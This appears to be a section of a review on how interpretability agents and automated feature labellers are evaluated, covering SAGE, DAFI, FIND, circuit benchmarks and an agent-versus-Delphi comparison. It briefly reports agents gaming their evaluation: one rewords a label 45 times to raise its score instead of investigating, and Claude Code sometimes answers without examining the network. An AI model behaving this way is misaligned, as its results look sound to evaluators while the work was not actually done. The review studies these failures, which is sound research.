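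These values of $c$ come from multiple-choice questions. Labellers can write anything, so their mistakes would almost never match if they were random, but mistakes about features are unlikely to be random. If "Let's break down" appears in every passage, several labellers may independently write "step-by-step reasoning", a natural summary of what they see. Vague wording also makes agreement easier, since "related to reasoning" is compatible with many more specific labels.

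Using a different type of model as a judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, the model that returns probabilities for fixed answers, and with a similar model from another company. The two types of judge made many of the same errors and agreed with each other more than with human labels. The study lists several possible causes, including similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't separate them. Some of the models' apparent shared errors could therefore come from conventions that the raters never wrote down.

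Kim, Lee and colleagues recognise that their labellers may share biases, so they added the scores as a second form of evidence. They also cite evidence that language models can produce misleading labels, which agreement between models might not reveal. But Llama wrote one of the three labels and did the fuzzing and detection. The embedding score doesn't need Llama, but it mostly reflects the topic of a passage. All the labels and scores also depend on text from a corpus in which "wait" and reasoning usually appear together.

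Agreement is still useful for deciding which features to inspect first, since those the labellers disagree on are more likely to need attention. But evidence for an abstract label has to come from text where the concept and its usual words appear separately. For "reasoning", that means arguments without "wait" or "therefore", and passages that use those words without arguing for anything. If the feature fires on the arguments but not on the other passages, this supports the label in a way that agreement between three labellers reading the same corpus could not.

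## Agents that design their own tests

Texts that separate a concept from its usual words, such as arguments without "therefore", are rare in an ordinary corpus, so someone has to write them. A one-pass labeller can't, because it receives a fixed set of passages and returns a label. An interpretability agent is a language model that experiments before it answers: it proposes explanations, writes inputs that should tell them apart, reads the responses and revises. Researchers have graded such agents on systems with planted answers, against published human findings, and with the same automated scores they use for ordinary labels.

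### One feature through the loop

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent for SAE features in which OpenAI's GPT-5 does all the reasoning. It starts from the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, as a one-pass labeller might, but writes four competing explanations instead of one. For each explanation, it then writes text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right. The code runs this text through the model under study and returns the activations, and GPT-5 chooses what to do next:

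- accept the explanation, if the feature responds as predicted;
- reject it, if repeated tests fail;
- refine it, if the response only partly fits;
- keep it for now and write a different test, if the response contradicts the prediction.

When every explanation has been accepted or rejected, or the agent runs out of turns, GPT-5 combines the accepted ones into a final label. A polysemantic feature can have several accepted explanations.

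Neuronpedia's label for feature 24625 of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B described English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", which did not activate the feature, and "can't", whose ending did, so the agent narrowed the label to that word. For a Gemma feature with a label about thread synchronisation in software, SAGE tested locking code in Python, C++ and Java, all of which activated the feature. It also wrote a hard negative, "He turned the lock on the door", which did not activate it.

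Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models, using GPT-5 for both. They had a language model write sentences from each label and counted how many raised the feature's activation to at least half its highest value in the original ten passages. The success rate, averaged over the twelve layers, was 0.30 for the one-pass labels and 0.59 for SAGE's. The simulation score rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

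The larger gain is on a test very similar to the one SAGE uses to choose its labels. A label that is too narrow can still pass this test, as it can with the generated pictures in *CoSy*. Simulation penalises such labels, so the smaller gain there is probably the better guide to how much the labels improved.

### How much revision helps

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports larger benefits from a similar loop. The agent tests each explanation on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not, then ranks all the explanations on seven measures. A revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

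These figures are less impressive than they look because one original explanation was compared with up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revised one would score highest 80% of the time. The figure expected by chance is lower in practice because revised explanations of the same feature tend to resemble each other. Still, a fair test would have compared the original with only the final revision.

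A newer agent called DAFI also tests whether labels are too broad. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), DAFI writes some prompts that fit the label and others that fall just outside it. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two kinds of prompt. On 100 Gemma features, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. DAFI's labels scored 82.1% before any revision, so revision added about nine points. As with SAGE, the agent revised its labels to do well on the same score that the paper reports.

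DAFI also labels a feature's effect on the output and the connection between input and output. The input and output labels differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both labels were reliable.

These experiments take a lot of compute and money. DAFI uses about 760,000 tokens per feature. Oikarinen and colleagues paid between $65 and $116 to label 100 vision neurons with MAIA, the image-model agent in their crowdsourced comparison, and some neurons needed a second attempt because the first produced no label. *AnyBottle* (2026), which presents a way to build image classifiers on a small set of concepts, describes agents as impractical for a whole SAE but practical after most of its features have been discarded.

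### Functions whose code is known

Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built one of the first benchmarks for interpretability agents. It contains more than 2,000 functions that an agent can run on inputs of its choice but can't look inside:

- 1,000 numeric functions, such as straight lines, sine waves and sums of two simpler functions;
- 1,000 functions on strings, such as reversing a word and then replacing a letter;
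- 200 functions that return how strongly a word relates to a hidden concept, 60 of which combine two concepts in the manner of a polysemantic neuron;
- functions that look up a fact, such as a country's capital.

The string and numeric functions are ordinary code. For the other two kinds, a small language model, Vicuna, follows hidden instructions. Schwettmann and colleagues also made some functions messier. They added random noise to 15% of the basic numeric functions, replaced another 15% with random values over part of their range, and trained small neural networks to approximate some of the rest. A fact function might return the capital of every country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined".

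The agents had to describe each function in words, code or both. A numeric answer passed if its code reproduced the true function closely enough:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^2\big]} < 0.1$$

where $f$ is the true function, $g$ is the agent's version and $x$ runs from -128 to 128. Code for a string function had to give exactly the right output on test inputs. To grade descriptions in words, another language model read the description and picked which of three examples came from the function, so guessing was right a third of the time.

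GPT-4 was the best agent, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code passed for 33% of numeric functions and 23% of string functions. Its verbal descriptions of the string functions scored 0.82, much higher than its code did, because picking one example out of three does not require an exact description. Llama 2 often made up a function's outputs instead of running it, and scored about as well as guessing on several kinds of function.

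For the hidden concept "road transport", GPT-4 first tried six common words, and only "car" got a high value. It then tested other vehicles and found 0.98 for "bus", 0.95 for "motorcycle", 0.13 for "train" and nearly 0 for "helicopter". Its final answer was "ground transportation vehicles", which includes trains even though the function had barely responded to them. The method works only if one of the first words is close to the concept. Agents tended to begin with words like "apple" and "dog", which are no help in identifying a function that responds to arachnids. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few example words to start from, including two related to the concept, its score on concept functions rose from 0.56 to 0.89. It also scored 0.89 with the examples and no experiments. On fact functions, adding experiments to the examples raised the score from 0.74 to 0.92.

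In another case, GPT-4 collected the right data but gave an answer that contradicted it. It evaluated a function at every whole number from -50 to 50, and the output fell from 8.05 at an input of 5 to 0.76 at an input of 8. Its answer placed the drop between -6 and 0. The misplaced drop affects only a small part of the range, so the error by the formula above is roughly 0.04 and the answer would pass. A lenient test can therefore accept a wrong description even when the correct answer is known.

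### Planted answers for stronger agents

Later benchmarks resemble neural networks more closely. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) tested MAIA on artificial vision neurons with known descriptions and found it comparable to human experts. MAIA can generate and edit images as well as retrieve them, so it can change one object in a picture and check whether the neuron still responds. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) tested agents on 130 vision models, each built to depend on a known attribute. An agent that checked its conclusions and ran new experiments when it found inconsistencies did better than agents that didn't.

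Outside interpretability, *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, 2025) also found that language models identify hidden programs and equations better when they choose their own inputs. The paper describes two common failures that experiments can reduce: assuming too much about the system beforehand and ignoring the data. GPT-4's misplaced drop is an example of the second.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers whose inner workings are known. Each transformer began as a short program, such as one that tracks what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". A compiler turned the program into a network, and further training made its weights look more natural while preserving the role of each component. The agent was told which components mattered, 163 in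 all, and had to work out what each one did and what task the network performed.

The table shows how often agents chose the right role from five broad options, how well they described each component on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often they identified the task. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. The last column comes from a separate test on ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers.

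| Agent | Role | Description | Task | Llama components described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1 of 10 |

Always choosing the most common role would score 0.44, so the agents learned something from their experiments. But Gemini, which wrote the best descriptions on the planted networks, got seven of the ten Llama components wrong. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because the answer was visible in the component's output. Ten components of one circuit are too few to rank the agents, but they show that a good result on planted networks may not carry over to a naturally trained model.

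The agents' first hypotheses usually followed from what they had observed, but the agents had more trouble testing these hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified the task about 77% of the time, as often as their own agent did. In 12 cases it only observed the network without intervening, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. An agent can evidently give the right answer without investigating what it describes, and you can't detect this by grading only the answer.

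Newer models still often fail to work out hidden systems. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents try to rebuild an electronic circuit by experimenting with its input and output pins. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded completely in 21 of 54 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 20, and no other model did so in more than seven. The results suggest that planted answers can still distinguish strong agents from weak ones, although the test used electronic circuits rather than SAE features.

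### Grading agents against published findings

For a naturally trained model, the closest thing to ground truth is published analysis by human researchers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, collected six analyses of circuits, the groups of components that a language model uses for a particular task. Most of the components are attention heads, which move information from one token to another. In the best-known task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The published analysis of GPT-2 groups the relevant heads by role, and one group, the "name movers", copies the right name to the end of the sentence.

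The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, investigated one component at a time. It could see which tokens a head attended to, translate the head's output into likely next words, and copy activations between prompts (activation patching). After each round it wrote several hypotheses and chose further experiments. It then grouped the components by role. GPT-5, as judge, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published descriptions for that circuit.

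Over three runs of every analysis, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. Its descriptions often matched the published roles, but it had no consistent advantage over a one-pass baseline, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description immediately. The judge chooses from only two to seven published roles per circuit, so a vague description can still match the right one. This could hide some of the benefit of careful experiments.

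Some of the agent's apparent errors were mistakes or oversimplifications in the published work. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The published description may be reasonable for the prompts the researchers used, but it doesn't describe the head well in general, and an agent that noticed this would still lose marks for disagreeing with it.

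### Remembering or guessing the answer

The published findings may also be in the agent's training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit, it listed specific heads and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of familiarity with the circuit. Claude's output during the analysis itself never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms, though one from the one-pass system used "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published roles perfectly, but an imperfect score doesn't rule out that the model had seen the answers.

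Claude did not say it knew the other analyses, but it could guess some of their findings. In the entity-tracking task, a model reads what each of several boxes contains and then has to say what is in one of them. Claude proposed an algorithm close to the published one, since there are only so many sensible ways to do such a task.

To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results by mixing them with randomly shuffled ones. If $\alpha$ is the share of shuffled data, the agent received

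$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

On the IOI circuit, accuracy fell sharply once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, for both the agent and the one-pass system. Claude must therefore have been using the results, since answers from memory alone would not have changed. Accuracy changed little below 0.7. This could be because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because the pattern was still visible through the noise, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Testing on an unpublished circuit would distinguish them more directly, which is one reason Khan and colleagues excluded IOI from their benchmark.

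### Exchanging components with the same role

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging them should hardly change the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (its KQ circuit) and another that determines what information it copies from them (its OV circuit). For every pair of heads, they swapped each set separately on 40 examples and measured how far the next-token predictions moved. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

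$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions before and after the swap.

A good grouping puts heads that are close to each other in the same group. The silhouette score measures this for each head as $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.4, the score is 0.5. A score below zero means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score over all heads in a circuit, and the scores for the agent and the one-pass system are also averaged over their runs.

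| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | -0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | -0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia | -0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | -0.18 | 0.16 | -0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | -0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | -0.24 | 0.17 | -0.13 | -0.09 |

The groups published by human researchers scored best or tied for best on every circuit, and all the others beat random groups. Groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the published ones, except on the Pythia circuit, where there was almost no relationship. This is some evidence that the measure detects real similarities in function. But even the published groups scored far below the maximum of 1. The roles may be less distinct than the papers suggest, or two heads may do the same job but not be interchangeable, for instance because they sit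 in different layers and receive different inputs.

An agent can beat the experts on this test, which is impossible when its groupings are compared with published roles. On the acronym circuit, the best groupings from both systems scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published grouping. These high scores may be due to chance, since each system produced fifteen groupings per circuit and averaged about zero on this one. The score also doesn't depend on the descriptions, so a group of all the name movers would get the same score even if the agent had called them punctuation detectors.

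### An agent, Delphi and human experts

SAE features rarely have published analyses, so most researchers use automated scores instead. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent they built to correct the mistakes of Delphi, EleutherAI's one-pass labelling library. They had first read Delphi's labels for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 of the labels inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the next token, two were wrong and three were hard to read.

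Their agent could look at examples from the whole activation range, write its own test sentences, score its draft labels and steer the model. They compared it with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers, who used Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the labels for both automated methods and scored the labels from all three. The table gives average scores on 27 features, in per cent.

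| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The agent and Delphi each had the best label for 13 features, and the experts had the best label for one. Delphi labeled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Their label scored 59%, although it covers Delphi's phrase and two others.

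Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer penalises the qualifications a careful label needs. Weak activations make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the strongest ones, so a label that accounts for them is longer and harder to apply. They also suggest that there is a limit to how well any method can score, because many SAE features have no short, accurate description. They call the low human scores weak evidence for this.

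The low scores support the first explanation better than the second. If the features were the problem, the experts should have done about as well as the automated methods, but they did much worse. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the label with the highest score also beat both the agent and Delphi, so higher scores were possible. One of the experts' labels scored about 30%, well below guessing, even though it was accurate in manual tests. The scorer must have systematically misapplied it, and a stronger scorer might not. The experts had also written their labels to meet other criteria, such as describing effects on the output, which detection and fuzzing don't test. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, human labels had done about as well as automated ones or better.

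The score also influenced how the agent behaved. On one feature, it ran five rounds of experiments and then, instead of investigating further, reworded its label 45 times for a gain of 2%. It rarely used steering, because what it learned that way didn't raise its score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. But when they compared the labels side by side, the agent's were usually shorter and clearer, and it had corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. In one case, Delphi attributed a feature to the word "on", and the agent found that the feature responded to words about television.

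### When the agent knows more than the reference

An agent can't improve on a planted answer that is complete and correct, so planted answers are good for finding an agent's mistakes but can't show whether it would discover something new in a real model. When agents are graded against published findings or by automated scores, a better answer may get a lower grade. For example, the agent that doubted the previous-token head disagreed with the published role, and a more accurate label than "The phrase 'so far'" may be harder for Haiku to apply. The grade doesn't distinguish a better answer from a mistake in either case.

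A new experiment can settle a disagreement between the agent and the reference if they predict different results. Haklay and colleagues settled the question of the previous-token head by measuring its attention on 150 new examples, without having to trust either the agent or the original paper. The same approach would work for the "so far" feature. Delphi's label implies that the feature does not fire on "to date", while the experts' label implies that it fires on "to". Anyone with access to Gemma can run a few dozen sentences containing "to date" through the model and see which label is right.
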